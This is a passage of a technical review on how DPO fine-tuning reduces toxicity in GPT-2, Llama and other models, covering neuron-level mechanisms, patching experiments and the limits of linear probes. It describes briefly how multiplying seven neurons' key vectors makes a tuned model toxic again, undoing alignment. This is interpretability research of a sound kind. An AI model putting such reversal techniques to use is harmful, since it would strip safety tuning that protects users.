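Lee and colleagues looked for the source of the offset in the value vectors of earlier layers. They compared the direction of the offset at layer 19 with the direction in which each earlier value vector had moved during training. To their surprise, most had moved in the opposite direction to the offset, and this pattern was stronger in the layers just before 19.

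Small changes to the value vectors of idle neurons can add up to a shift in the residual stream because idle neurons in GPT-2 have slightly negative activations, which GeLU keeps above about −0.17. Suppose a neuron has an activation of −0.1, and training changes its value vector by −0.001 along the direction of the offset. The change adds −0.1 × −0.001, or +0.0001, along the offset, so ten thousand such neurons would together move the residual stream by a full unit. Yang and colleagues found that 87% of GPT-2 medium's neurons have negative average activations on the challenge prompts, so many neurons could contribute in this way.

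This is less strange than it sounds, because it follows from the chain rule. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream, so that moving the stream along $-\mathbf{g}$ lowers the loss. A value vector enters the stream multiplied by its activation $m_i$, so its own gradient is $m_i\mathbf{g}$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\Delta\mathbf{v}_i = -\eta\, m_i\,\mathbf{g}, \qquad m_i\,\Delta\mathbf{v}_i = -\eta\, m_i^2\,\mathbf{g}$$

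The update's contribution to the residual stream always points along $-\mathbf{g}$, because $m_i^2$ can't be negative. The value vector itself moves along $-\mathbf{g}$ only if its activation is positive, and it moves along $\mathbf{g}$ if its activation is negative. The optimiser in this study also rescales each entry of the gradient, but this keeps the signs and so keeps the pattern. Any loss that shifts GPT-2's residual stream would probably leave the same pattern, even if the loss had nothing to do with toxicity.

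The directions also leave open how much of the offset the value vectors account for. Writing the tuned model's quantities with a prime, the change in one neuron's contribution splits into two parts:

$$m'_i\mathbf{v}'_i - m_i\mathbf{v}_i = m'_i(\mathbf{v}'_i-\mathbf{v}_i) + (m'_i-m_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Lee and colleagues' account covers the first part, where the value vector moves. In the second part, the value vector stays the same, but the neuron fires more or less than before because its key vector or input has shifted slightly. Attention heads also contribute to the offset. Lee and colleagues report cosine similarities but not sizes, so the movement of the value vectors could account for most of the offset or a small part of it.

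The first part should be nearly the same for every input, since neurons that are idle on one prompt are mostly idle on the next. A model could also get a nearly constant vector from its bias terms, the fixed numbers that each layer adds regardless of input. In the first version of the paper, Lee and colleagues asked whether updating only the bias terms would reproduce the effect of DPO. They left the question open, and it doesn't appear in the conference version. Answering it would be a good test of the account, because if bias terms alone could match DPO, a constant offset would be enough to explain the lower toxicity.

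### Switching the neurons back on

In their last experiment, Lee and colleagues took the seven neurons whose value vectors lie closest to the probe and multiplied their key vectors by ten in the tuned model. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, just above the untuned model's 0.453. Perplexity stayed at 23.30, so the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. They conclude that the model had reverted to its toxic behaviour, and that this helps explain why people can undo alignment so easily.

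Multiplying the key vectors of seven of the model's 98,304 neurons by ten makes the tuned model about as toxic as the original, so DPO had not destroyed these neurons' ability to cause toxic output. Perplexity stayed stable, which suggests that the effect is selective. Scaling a key vector has little effect on text where the neuron is inactive, and these neurons are presumably inactive through most of Wikipedia. The test is therefore more convincing than pushing the last layer towards swear words, which would affect every sentence.

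However, the intervention does more than undo the offset. Lee and colleagues describe it as enlarging the neurons' activation regions, but by their own definition the regions stay the same size, because multiplying $\mathbf{k}$ by ten doesn't change the sign of $\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x}$. The scaling instead changes how strongly a neuron fires inside its region. An input of 0.5 gives an activation of 0.35 before scaling and 5.0 after it, about 14 times as much. An input of −0.5 gives −0.15 before scaling and practically zero after it, so a neuron that DPO had pushed well out of its region would stay inactive.

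GPT-2's neurons also have a bias term, which Lee and colleagues leave out of their equations. With a bias of −1, a neuron fires only when $\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is above 1. After $\mathbf{k}$ is scaled by 10, the neuron fires when $\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is above 0.1, so the region that activates it grows. With or without the bias, toxicity could only return because $\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ was still positive for many tokens after DPO. DPO had moved the residual stream towards the edge of the toxic regions, or just past it, but not far away.

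Neither version of the paper reports the result of applying the same amplification to the untuned model, in the main text or the appendix. Without that comparison, the return to 0.458 can be interpreted in at least two ways.

If amplifying the seven neurons had raised the untuned model's toxicity score from 0.453 to about 0.70, the same 0.25 increase as in the tuned model, the neurons would add toxicity to any model. DPO's reduction would then remain, achieved by some other route. If the untuned model had instead stayed near 0.45 because those neurons were already contributing as much toxicity as they could, the bypass account would look much stronger, since amplification would matter only where DPO had turned the neurons down.

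The close match between 0.458 and 0.453 shouldn't count for much either. It depends on choosing seven neurons and a factor of ten, and Lee and colleagues report no other combination for GPT-2. A more direct test would restore the toxic neurons in the tuned model to their pre-DPO activations and measure how much toxicity returned.

The experiment shows that these neurons can cause toxicity in the tuned model, but not that DPO works by silencing them. Yang and colleagues later found that toxic neurons account for only about a fifth to a quarter of DPO's effect in GPT-2. The missing control would be easy to run, because Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) provide the models, data and experiments in their public code repository, *dpo toxic*.

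### Llama 2 gives a weaker result

The conference version repeats the work on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. DPO lowered its toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138, and every parameter again had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. F1 on ordinary text fell more than in GPT-2, from 0.227 to 0.194.

Llama 2's neurons are gated, so the activation is a product of two terms:

$$m_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_{1,i}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}_{2,i}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

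The first factor is the gate, and a gate near zero blocks the second factor. In Llama 2, both factors fell after DPO for the three toxic neurons that Lee and colleagues plot, and they did not find the backward-moving value vectors. They describe this as a different mechanism, in which the gate turns the toxic neurons off.

The two mechanisms may be closer than this suggests. Both factors depend on the residual stream and on weights that hardly changed, so if the factors fell, the residual stream almost certainly shifted in Llama 2 as well. The missing backward pattern also has a simple explanation. Value vectors move against the offset only when their activations are negative, and Yang and colleagues found negative average activations in just half of the neurons of Llama 3.1, a later model with the same kind of gate. If Llama 2 is similar, about half of its value vectors would move against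 the offset and half with it, even if the offset were much like GPT-2's.

Reactivation only partly restored toxicity in Llama 2. Forcing the gates of as few as eight toxic neurons to 1 raised toxicity from 0.138 to 0.217, and multiplying the second factor by three raised it to 0.244, recovering 36% and 48% of the toxicity that DPO had removed. According to the abstract of the published paper, the method reverts "them", meaning both models, to their toxic behaviour. This is true of GPT-2 but overstates the result for Llama 2. The experiment also lacked a control in which the untuned Llama 2 received the same interventions.

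### What the tuned model still represents

Lee and colleagues trained one probe for each model, before DPO. They don't report how well it worked on the tuned model's activations or whether a newly trained probe would do better. Their evidence that toxicity survives therefore concerns what certain neurons write into the residual stream. It shows little about whether the tuned model still recognises toxic text in its input, and it can't rule out that DPO reorganised how the model encodes such text.

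Under their account, the old probe should work on the tuned model with only a new threshold. If DPO adds the same offset $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the residual stream for every input, the probe's score for each text changes by the same amount, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$, where $\mathbf{w}$ is the probe vector, so the gap between toxic and harmless texts does not change. If the probe also needed a new direction, the offset would have to differ between inputs, and "bypass" would be too simple a name for what DPO did.

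## Where DPO's toxicity reduction comes from in four models

Multiplying the key vectors of seven neurons by ten made the tuned GPT-2 abusive again, but that experiment didn't show whether DPO had worked by reducing those neurons' activation. Yang and colleagues tested this by tuning GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B on Lee and colleagues' preference pairs, then measuring how much of the drop in toxicity particular neurons could account for. The 256 neurons closest to the toxicity direction accounted for 24% of the drop in GPT-2 and only 2.5% in Gemma. Andrew Lee, who led the original study, is also an author of this correction to it.

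### Measuring one neuron's part

Yang and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution in two ways. One is the change in its projection on the toxicity direction. Let $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ be the vector of their toxicity probe, scaled to length 1. A neuron adds $m_i\mathbf{v}_i$ to the residual stream, and the part of this that lies along $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is its projection. With a prime for the model after DPO, the change is

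$$\Delta_i = (m_i\mathbf{v}_i - m'_i\mathbf{v}'_i)\cdot\hat{\mathbf{w}}$$

where each activation is an average over the 1,199 challenge prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt. A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the neuron pushes less towards toxic words after DPO.

This analysis tracks changes along only one direction, so it misses any effect a neuron has by changing how later layers respond. The direction also comes from the last layer and may be a poor guide to early ones. That mismatch could explain why the net change in the first ten or so layers is negligible.

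The other measure, activation patching into the untuned model, does include effects on later layers. But it holds each patched neuron at its average post-DPO activation for every token, so a toxic neuron can't fire in bursts, even on tokens where it still would after DPO. Patching therefore probably overstates how much DPO reduced toxicity by quieting toxic neurons.

### Toxic neurons explain a fifth of the effect in GPT-2

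Yang and colleagues patched two sets of toxic neurons. The narrower set contains neurons whose value vector has a toxic word among its ten nearest tokens. The broader set is the 256 neurons whose value vectors lie closest to the probe. In GPT-2, patching the 59 neurons in the narrower set lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.479, while DPO lowered it to 0.210. Their share of DPO's effect is

$$\frac{0.545-0.479}{0.545-0.210}=\frac{0.066}{0.335}\approx 19.7\%$$

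| Model | Untuned | After DPO | Neurons with a toxic word patched | 256 closest neurons patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.479 (59 neurons, 19.7%) | 0.465 (23.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.491 (7 neurons, 2.0%) | 0.488 (3.1%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.487 (3 neurons, 0.4%) | 0.482 (2.5%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.505 (14 neurons, 0.6%) | 0.455 (16.5%) |

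The smallest shares come from differences of 0.001 to 0.005 in the toxicity score, and the tables have no error bars, so it is hard to tell 0.4% from 2%. Yang and colleagues also give two scores for Mistral after DPO, 0.191 and 0.221. With the higher score, the 256 neurons' share would be 18%.

Model size explains some of the variation, because 256 neurons are 0.26% of GPT-2's MLP neurons but only 0.06% of Llama's. Size can't explain all of it, since Mistral has as many neurons as Llama and a share five times as large. The search may also have worked less well in Llama, where the tokens nearest to the probe include "en", "kommen" and "iyah" as well as swear words. A probe that points slightly the wrong way will miss some of the neurons that promote insults.

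The GPT-2 result is the best supported. In *Beyond Toxic Neurons*, an earlier version of the study, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) ran the test on the DPO-tuned GPT-2 that Lee and colleagues had trained, with Perspective as the classifier. Patching 128 toxic neurons lowered toxicity from 0.453 to 0.404. DPO lowered it to 0.208, so patching again accounted for 20% of DPO's reduction.

They also set the activations of all 128 toxic neurons to zero, which gave a toxicity score of 0.409. Zeroing only the 36 with positive average activations lowered it slightly more, to 0.398, because inactive toxic neurons have negative activations that slightly suppress toxic words. This is a stronger argument against the bypass account than the patching share. GPT-2 without its active toxic neurons is still 88% as toxic as before, so turning them down can't explain why DPO more than halved the score.

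### Almost half the neurons move the wrong way

If the 59 neurons account for a fifth of the effect, the rest must come from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found small changes in activation in almost every neuron, averaging from 0.66% in Llama to 16.71% in Mistral. These changes lowered the toxicity projection of 58% of GPT-2's neurons and raised it for the other 42%. In the three larger models, they lowered it for 52% to 53% of neurons and raised it for 47% to 48%.

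In the first version of their study, Yang and colleagues reported reductions in GPT-2 totaling 48.0 and a net reduction of 7.2, so increases elsewhere cancelled about 85% of the reductions.

The 2025 paper describes this as a balance, in which DPO "delicately redistributes" toxic signals across the network. But its appendix reports that the correlation between a neuron's change in activation and its alignment with the toxicity probe was at most 0.004 in every model, and concludes that the changes are largely random. If DPO shifted activations up or down without regard to what each neuron writes, about half of the neurons would write less toxicity and half more. Most of the changes may be random in this way, with a slight overall tendency to lower toxicity.

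Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, report a seemingly opposite result. They compared neuron activations before and after several detoxification methods, including DPO. For every method, activations changed most in the neurons most aligned with the toxicity direction or most opposed to it, and least in the neurons between these extremes.

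Both findings can be true because Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues measured the size of each change but not its sign, and a correlation of signed changes can be zero even when the changes are large at both ends of the range. The correlation also covers every neuron in the model, and the vast majority have value vectors almost at right angles to the probe. DPO may well change toxic neurons more than ordinary ones without consistently moving them down. On a sample toxic continuation, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found that DPO's changes to the hidden states were small and spread over many tokens and layers, consistent with Yang and colleagues' results.

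### Four groups of neurons

Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose projection decreased into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the average activation before DPO was positive or negative. Each example in the table assumes that the value vector's component along the toxicity direction is 0.5 or −0.5. All four changes lower the projection by 0.02. The percentages are shares of the neurons whose projection decreased.

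| Group | Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Example of the change | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | Towards toxicity | Positive | 0.30 to 0.26 | 6.9% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| TN | Towards toxicity | Negative | −0.10 to −0.14 | 39.1% | 24.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| AP | Away from toxicity | Positive | 0.30 to 0.34 | 3.2% | 24.6% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
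| AN | Away from toxicity | Negative | −0.10 to −0.06 | 50.9% | 25.5% | 28.6% | 29.8% |

The toxic neurons that Lee and colleagues saw firing less belong to TP. The neurons in AP and AN are anti-toxic, meaning that their value vectors point away from the toxicity direction. To illustrate this, Yang and colleagues reversed the most strongly opposed value vectors and listed the words they then promote. Reversing one such vector in layer 17 of Gemma gives "idiot", "moron" and "stupid", so the neuron makes those words less likely when it fires. When its activation is slightly negative, it makes them slightly more likely. DPO can therefore reduce toxicity by raising the activation of anti-toxic neurons, which Lee and colleagues' account left out.

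However, the four groups are less of a discovery than they appear. Value vectors hardly change during DPO, so a neuron's projection can fall only if its activation moves in the right direction. A neuron's alignment and activation can each be positive or negative, so four groups cover every case. Any training that changed activations would produce the same groups, and within each group the activations would have to move as Yang and colleagues report.

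The group sizes are also close to what chance would give. In Llama, half of the neurons have negative average activations, so random changes would put about 25% in each group. In GPT-2, 87% do, so chance would put about 44% in each of TN and AN and about 6% in each of TP and AP.

TP and AN are larger than expected by chance in GPT-2, Gemma and Mistral, which is the main departure from those figures. Activations in these two groups move towards zero. Yang and colleagues found a weak tendency of this kind, with correlations between the starting activation and its change of 0.35 in Mistral, 0.26 in GPT-2, 0.10 in Gemma and 0.03 in Llama. They attribute it to regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be less extreme the next time. Llama has the weakest correlation and the most even groups, which fits that explanation.

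A check on GPT-2 suggests that the label "toxic-aligned" means little for most neurons. Yang and colleagues replaced the single probe with three toxicity directions, for strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms, and found that 74.7% of value vectors were aligned with at least one and opposed to at least one other. If the three signs were independent and random, the figure would be 75%. The sign of a typical neuron's alignment is therefore close to random, and whether the neuron is called toxic or anti-toxic depends more on the chosen direction than on the neuron.

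### Patching all four groups

Patching gives stronger evidence that the distributed changes matter. Yang and colleagues patched all the neurons in the four groups at once.

| Model | Toxicity after DPO | Toxicity with four groups patched | F1 untuned | F1 after DPO | F1 with four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.210 | 0.139 | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.170 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.207 |
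| Gemma-2-2B | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.213 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.191 | 0.138 | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.209 |

Patching makes GPT-2 and Mistral less toxic than DPO does. In Llama and Gemma, it achieves 85% and 94% of DPO's reduction. Patching can reduce toxicity more than DPO because it leaves out the neurons that DPO shifted toward more toxicity. When Yang and colleagues patched only those neurons, all four models became more toxic than their untuned versions. The increase was largest in GPT-2, where toxicity rose from 0.545 to 0.853.

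Patching lowers F1, the overlap with real Wikipedia continuations, by 5% to 12% relative to the untuned models. This is unsurprising, since more than half of a model's MLP neurons no longer respond to the text. It is more surprising that log perplexity, the prediction error on Wikipedia, didn't rise in GPT-2, Llama or Gemma. In the 2024 version, Yang and colleagues patched only the final token position, so log perplexity, which is averaged over whole passages, may understate the damage, and F1 is probably the better measure.

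This test is circular, though, because Yang and colleagues selected neurons whose changes reduced the toxicity projection, then showed that applying those changes reduces toxicity. If someone tuned GPT-2 on film reviews and patched only the neurons that happened to move away from the toxicity direction, toxicity would probably fall too, though perhaps by less. Without such a control, the experiment shows that thousands of small shifts along the probe direction can add up to DPO's effect, but not that this particular selection captures how DPO works.

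They also don't report what happens when all MLP neurons take their post-DPO values, including those that moved the wrong way. That would show how much of DPO's effect passes through MLP blocks, since attention heads may carry some of it. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026), a study that compared activations on toxic and harmless text, found toxicity signals in both attention and MLP components. In Qwen-2.5 the signal was strongest in the first few MLP layers, but in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct it was strongest in late layers, with similar scores for attention and MLPs.

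A group's share of the effect also depends on which other groups have already been patched. In the 2024 measurements on GPT-2, patching TP alone lowered toxicity by 0.118 and patching AN alone lowered it by 0.043, but patching both lowered it by 0.214, more than the sum of 0.161. The 19.7% for toxic neurons is their share when nothing else has changed. Restoring the same neurons to their old activations in the tuned model might give a larger figure, because every other change would already be in place.

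### Imitating DPO without training

Yang and colleagues then tried to reproduce DPO's effect without using anything from a tuned model. They classified all neurons by alignment and activation alone, picked a fraction $\beta$ of each group, and changed the activations by a small proportion $\alpha$. Toxic-aligned neurons went down and anti-toxic ones went up:

$$m^{\mathrm{edit}} = \begin{cases}(1-\alpha)\,m & \text{for TP and AN}\\ (1+\alpha)\,m & \text{for TN and AP}\end{cases}$$

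The signs look complicated, but they all do the same thing. Writing $c_i = m_i\,\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ for a neuron's projection, each edited neuron changes its projection by

$$c_i^{\mathrm{edit}} - c_i = -\alpha\,|c_i|$$

Each neuron pushes slightly away from toxicity, and the pushes add up because none of them oppose one another. The method is a form of steering spread over the layers instead of concentrated in the last one.

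With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.55$, a 1% change in 55% of the neurons gave these results.

| Model | Toxicity after DPO | Toxicity after editing | F1 after DPO | F1 after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.191 | 0.125 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

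At this setting, the editing method ties with DPO on Llama and has a lower F1 than DPO in every model, although Yang and colleagues say it consistently outperforms DPO. A larger $\beta$ reduces both toxicity and F1 further. They don't describe using a separate set of prompts to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the comparison may favour the editing method.

A second version doesn't need a probe. It takes the average embedding of five swear words, subtracts the average embedding of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome", and uses the result as the toxicity direction. With $\beta = 0.6$ it beat DPO on Gemma (0.216) and Mistral (0.162) and came close on GPT-2 (0.238) and Llama (0.258). That ten words are enough suggests that much of what these experiments reduce is swearing, which is what Detoxify is best at detecting.

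The evidence that DPO works through small distributed pushes comes from the activations measured after DPO. Yang and colleagues also treat the success of editing as validation of this account, reasoning that if such pushes reproduce the result, DPO probably works that way. But editing shows only that DPO could work that way. Subtracting the probe direction at the last layer also lowers toxicity, and nobody takes this as evidence that DPO acts only on the last layer.

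### Why earlier versions gave 31.8% and 4.9%

Two workshop versions of the study give other figures for GPT-2, which people may mistake for measurements of the same thing. According to the abstract of *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, only 31.8% of the reduction comes from deactivating toxic neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) put the share at 4.9% in *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*.

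| Share in GPT-2 | Neurons counted | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| 31.8% | Every toxic-aligned neuron that fired less positively after DPO | Sum of projection reductions |
| 4.9% | Only those of the 128 neurons closest to the probe whose positive activations fell | Sum of projection reductions |
| 19.7% | 59 neurons with a toxic word among their nearest tokens | Fall in toxicity score after patching |
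| 23.9% | 256 neurons closest to the probe | Fall in toxicity score after patching |

The 31.8% figure covers the whole TP group, which had about 4,000 neurons in the 2025 measurements. Most of those neurons had no obvious link to toxic words. The 4.9% figure covers at most 36 neurons.

Both figures are also shares of the gross reduction, before subtracting the neurons that moved the wrong way. The 31.8% share of the gross total of 48.0 is about 15.3, more than twice the net reduction of 7.2. If the gross total behind the 4.9% figure was the same, the few toxic neurons contributed about 2.4, a third of the net reduction. Neither percentage measures how much the changes in these neurons reduced the toxicity of the model's text, so the patching figures are better to quote.

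### Neurons that can produce toxicity and neurons whose change reduced it

Amplifying seven toxic neurons could bring back all of GPT-2's toxicity, yet in the patching experiment, 59 such neurons accounted for only a fifth of the toxicity DPO removed. These results do not contradict each other because the two experiments measure different things.

Suppose the untuned model's total push towards toxic words is 10 units and DPO lowers it to 5. Toxic neurons account for 1 of the 5 lost units, and thousands of small changes account for the other 4. Amplifying seven toxic neurons until they add 5 units brings the total back to 10, even though the thousands of small changes are still in place. This shows that the seven neurons are sufficient for toxic text when they fire much harder than usual. Finding the cause of the reduction requires knowing what DPO changed and what would have happened without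 that change. Yang and colleagues made this objection in the first version of their study, after repeating the amplification with factors of 2, 5 and 10.

Nor are the toxic neurons necessary for toxic text, since GPT-2 stayed nearly as toxic when Yang and colleagues switched them off.

Much of the bypass account still holds. Value vectors barely changed in any of the four models, so the neurons that promote swear words still promote them. Lee and colleagues were also right that many tiny weight changes add up to a shift in the residual stream. But the account is wrong that this shift reduces toxicity mainly by steering the stream away from the regions that activate a few toxic neurons. Thousands of neurons with no particular connection to insults also contribute to the reduction.

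Yang and colleagues infer that DPO leaves harmful abilities "thinly masked", so that small disruptions anywhere in the model could bring them back. They didn't test this by trying to make a tuned model toxic again; all of their patches and edits went into untuned models. A change spread across the model could be fragile, as they suggest, because ordinary retraining updates every weight at once. But it could also be harder to undo by hand, since there is no small set of components to change back.

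## What probes can and cannot show about a tuned model

A change spread across thousands of neurons is hard to trace one neuron at a time. A linear probe reads the whole residual stream at once, so it seems like a natural way to test whether toxicity survived tuning. The argument for suppression is that a probe can still detect toxicity in the tuned model's activations even though the model writes less toxic text than before, so tuning must have left toxicity in place and stopped it from reaching the output.

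A model may recognise toxic text without being able to write it, so a high probe score doesn't show that the model can still produce such text. The score also doesn't show that the model encodes toxicity, since the probe may have learned the task by itself, or that the model uses this information when it writes insults.

If someone deleted the output vectors for every swear word from GPT-2's final step, which converts the residual stream into words, the model could not print those words without learning the vectors again. But given the same text, every earlier layer would be unaffected, so a probe on the residual stream would detect toxicity as well as it did before, even though the model had lost the ability to swear.

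### Old probes, fresh probes and directions

Researchers use probes in three ways to compare a model before and after tuning. One is the old-probe test, in which they train a probe to detect a property in the base model, freeze the probe and apply it to the tuned model. If it still works, the tuned model encodes the property in roughly the same direction. If it fails, tuning may have erased the property, moved it to another direction, or shifted all the scores past the probe's threshold.

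In a fresh-probe test, researchers train a new probe on each model. If both probes score well, the property can be decoded from both models, though perhaps in unrelated ways.

In a direction comparison, researchers compute one direction per checkpoint (a saved stage of training), often by subtracting the average activation of one class from that of the other, and measure the cosine similarity between checkpoints. High similarity is good evidence that the encoding did not move. Low similarity is harder to interpret, because directions also vary within a single model. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained ten toxicity probes on the same model, Gemma-3-1B, using a different set of 500 examples for each. The average cosine similarity between the probes was only 0.25. A similarity of 0.25 between a base probe and a tuned probe would therefore not,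 by itself, be evidence that tuning had changed anything.

### What an offset does to a probe

A hypothetical neuron fires when the projection of a prompt's residual stream onto the neuron's key direction is above zero. Before tuning, the projections average 1.5 for toxic prompts and −2.5 for benign prompts, both with a standard deviation of 1. Tuning then lowers every projection by 2.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
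|---|---|---|
| Average for toxic prompts | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Average for benign prompts | −2.5 | −4.5 |
| Gap between the averages | 4 | 4 |
| Neuron's activation at the toxic average | 1.40 | −0.15 |
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Accuracy with the base probe's threshold (−0.5) | 97.7% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy with a refitted threshold | 97.7% | 97.7% |

AUC, which some papers write as AUROC, is the usual score for a probe. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, define it as $P(S_+ > S_-)$, which here is the chance that a random toxic text scores higher than a random benign one. A value of 0.5 is guessing. Adding the same constant $c$ to every score can't change it:

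$$P(S_+ + c > S_- + c) = P(S_+ > S_-)$$

The neuron no longer fires on the average toxic prompt, but its AUC is unchanged. The old threshold, halfway between the original averages, now misses half the toxic prompts. Moving it to −2.5 restores the old accuracy.

If tuning adds the same offset to the residual stream for every text, a newly trained linear probe does exactly as well on the tuned model as on the base model. The difference between the class averages also stays the same, because the offset cancels in the subtraction, so the base and tuned difference directions have a cosine similarity of 1.

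If an offset like the one Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2 were the same for every prompt, it would leave decodability intact, because it would shift all of a probe's scores equally. In a real model the offset varies somewhat from prompt to prompt, and only the varying part can affect the probe's AUC. A working probe would count against the claim that tuning had erased the model's representation of toxic text, but it couldn't show that the offset made the output less toxic.

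A probe's result also depends on where in the model it reads. In this example, a probe that read only the neuron's activation after GeLU would have an AUC of about 0.94 in the base model and 0.31 in the tuned one. The score drops below chance because most toxic prompts now produce a small negative activation, while benign prompts produce almost zero. Most of the information about toxicity is missing from this neuron's output, but all of it is present in the residual stream just before the neuron.

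### Recognising toxic text in order to avoid it

A good probe score may even be a sign of successful training. In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues examined more than 20 models from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families and found that they strongly encode how toxic their input is, particularly in the lower layers. Models that encoded it more strongly wrote less toxic text, and the evidence for this link was causal as well as correlational. If a strong internal signal meant a strong hidden tendency to write insults, one would expect those models to write more toxic text.

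The same pattern appears with harmful requests. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) trained linear probes on activations from just before the model begins its answer. The probes separated harmful requests from benign ones with an AUC above 0.9 in every model family tested. Harmful requests succeeded against the five tuned models between 0.3% and 8.7% of the time. The probes may work because the models learned to refuse harmful requests and so recognise them. This seems at least as likely as the suppression argument's explanation, that the probes found a hidden willingness to comply.

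### What the probe learns by itself

A probe is itself a trained model, so it can succeed at a task that the language model never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this in ELMo, a 2018 language model, using probes that label each word's part of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, so that "dog" might get tag 17 wherever it occurred. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only do well by memorising them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

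A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored about the same on the real task (97.3%) but 92.8% on random tags, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, though 71.2% on random tags is still a lot of memorising.

In their comparison of two ELMo layers, the linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0), so the two measures rank the layers differently. Comparisons between checkpoints can be similarly misleading. If a toxicity probe's accuracy fell by a point or two after tuning, it could mean that individual words had become harder to identify, with no change in how the model encodes toxicity.

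Hewitt and Liang's control, which compares a probe's accuracy on real labels with its accuracy on random ones, has been criticized. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probe that works by prompting and reports that it got 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its real accuracy. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the other tests pointed the other way. The researchers questioned the assumption that accuracy on random labels can come only from the probe, since the representation may make some random tasks easy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, nonetheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

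A toxicity probe needs a control for swear words more than one for memorised tags. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control design that would carry over to toxicity probes. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer. States from earlier positions do so more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, trained control probes on the shuffled labels, and subtracted the control probes' AUC from that of the real probes. The real probes' AUC was higher by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

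For toxicity, one would train the control probe on labels shuffled among comments that contain the same swear words. It could then learn which words tend to go with the toxic label, but nothing else about the comments. Without a control like this, it is hard to tell how much of the 94% accuracy of Lee and colleagues' probe comes from spotting swear words.

### When a probe fails

Poor probe scores are also weak evidence, in this case for removal. Hai and Li studied probes that read demographic attributes such as gender from hidden states. On pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", AUC was about 1.0 throughout their experiments. It drops sharply when only a fraction $\alpha$ of the texts carry a demographic marker. They derive the best AUC that any probe could reach when the marked classes are $s$ standard deviations apart:

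$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \tfrac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and each term covers one kind of pair that AUC might compare. If 30% of texts are marked and the classes are very far apart, both texts in a pair are marked 9% of the time, and the probe ranks them correctly. Exactly one is marked 42% of the time, and the probe is nearly always right because the formula puts unmarked texts halfway between the classes. Neither is marked in the other 49% of pairs, and the probe ranks those correctly half the time. The AUC is then 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245, or about 0.755, for a model that separates the marked classes perfectly.

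Small samples make this worse. Hai and Li's approximation for weak signals implies that with 100 held-out texts and classes one standard deviation apart, about half of the texts would have to carry the marker for a test with a 5% false-positive rate to detect it 80% of the time. A probe that fails to detect the marker under those conditions gives almost no information about the model, and Hai and Li recommend reporting such an audit as underpowered instead of calling the model unbiased.

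### Adding a causal check

Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model writes. Yang and colleagues trained toxicity probes that were over 91% accurate on each of their four models. Steering with the probe directions lowered toxicity in every model, so those directions do affect the output.

It doesn't show whether the direction plays the same role after tuning, however. Testing this would require steering the tuned model with the base model's direction, then comparing the effect with those of the tuned model's own direction and a random direction of the same length. Two studies did much of this for properties other than toxicity.

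### Truthfulness stays and refusal changes

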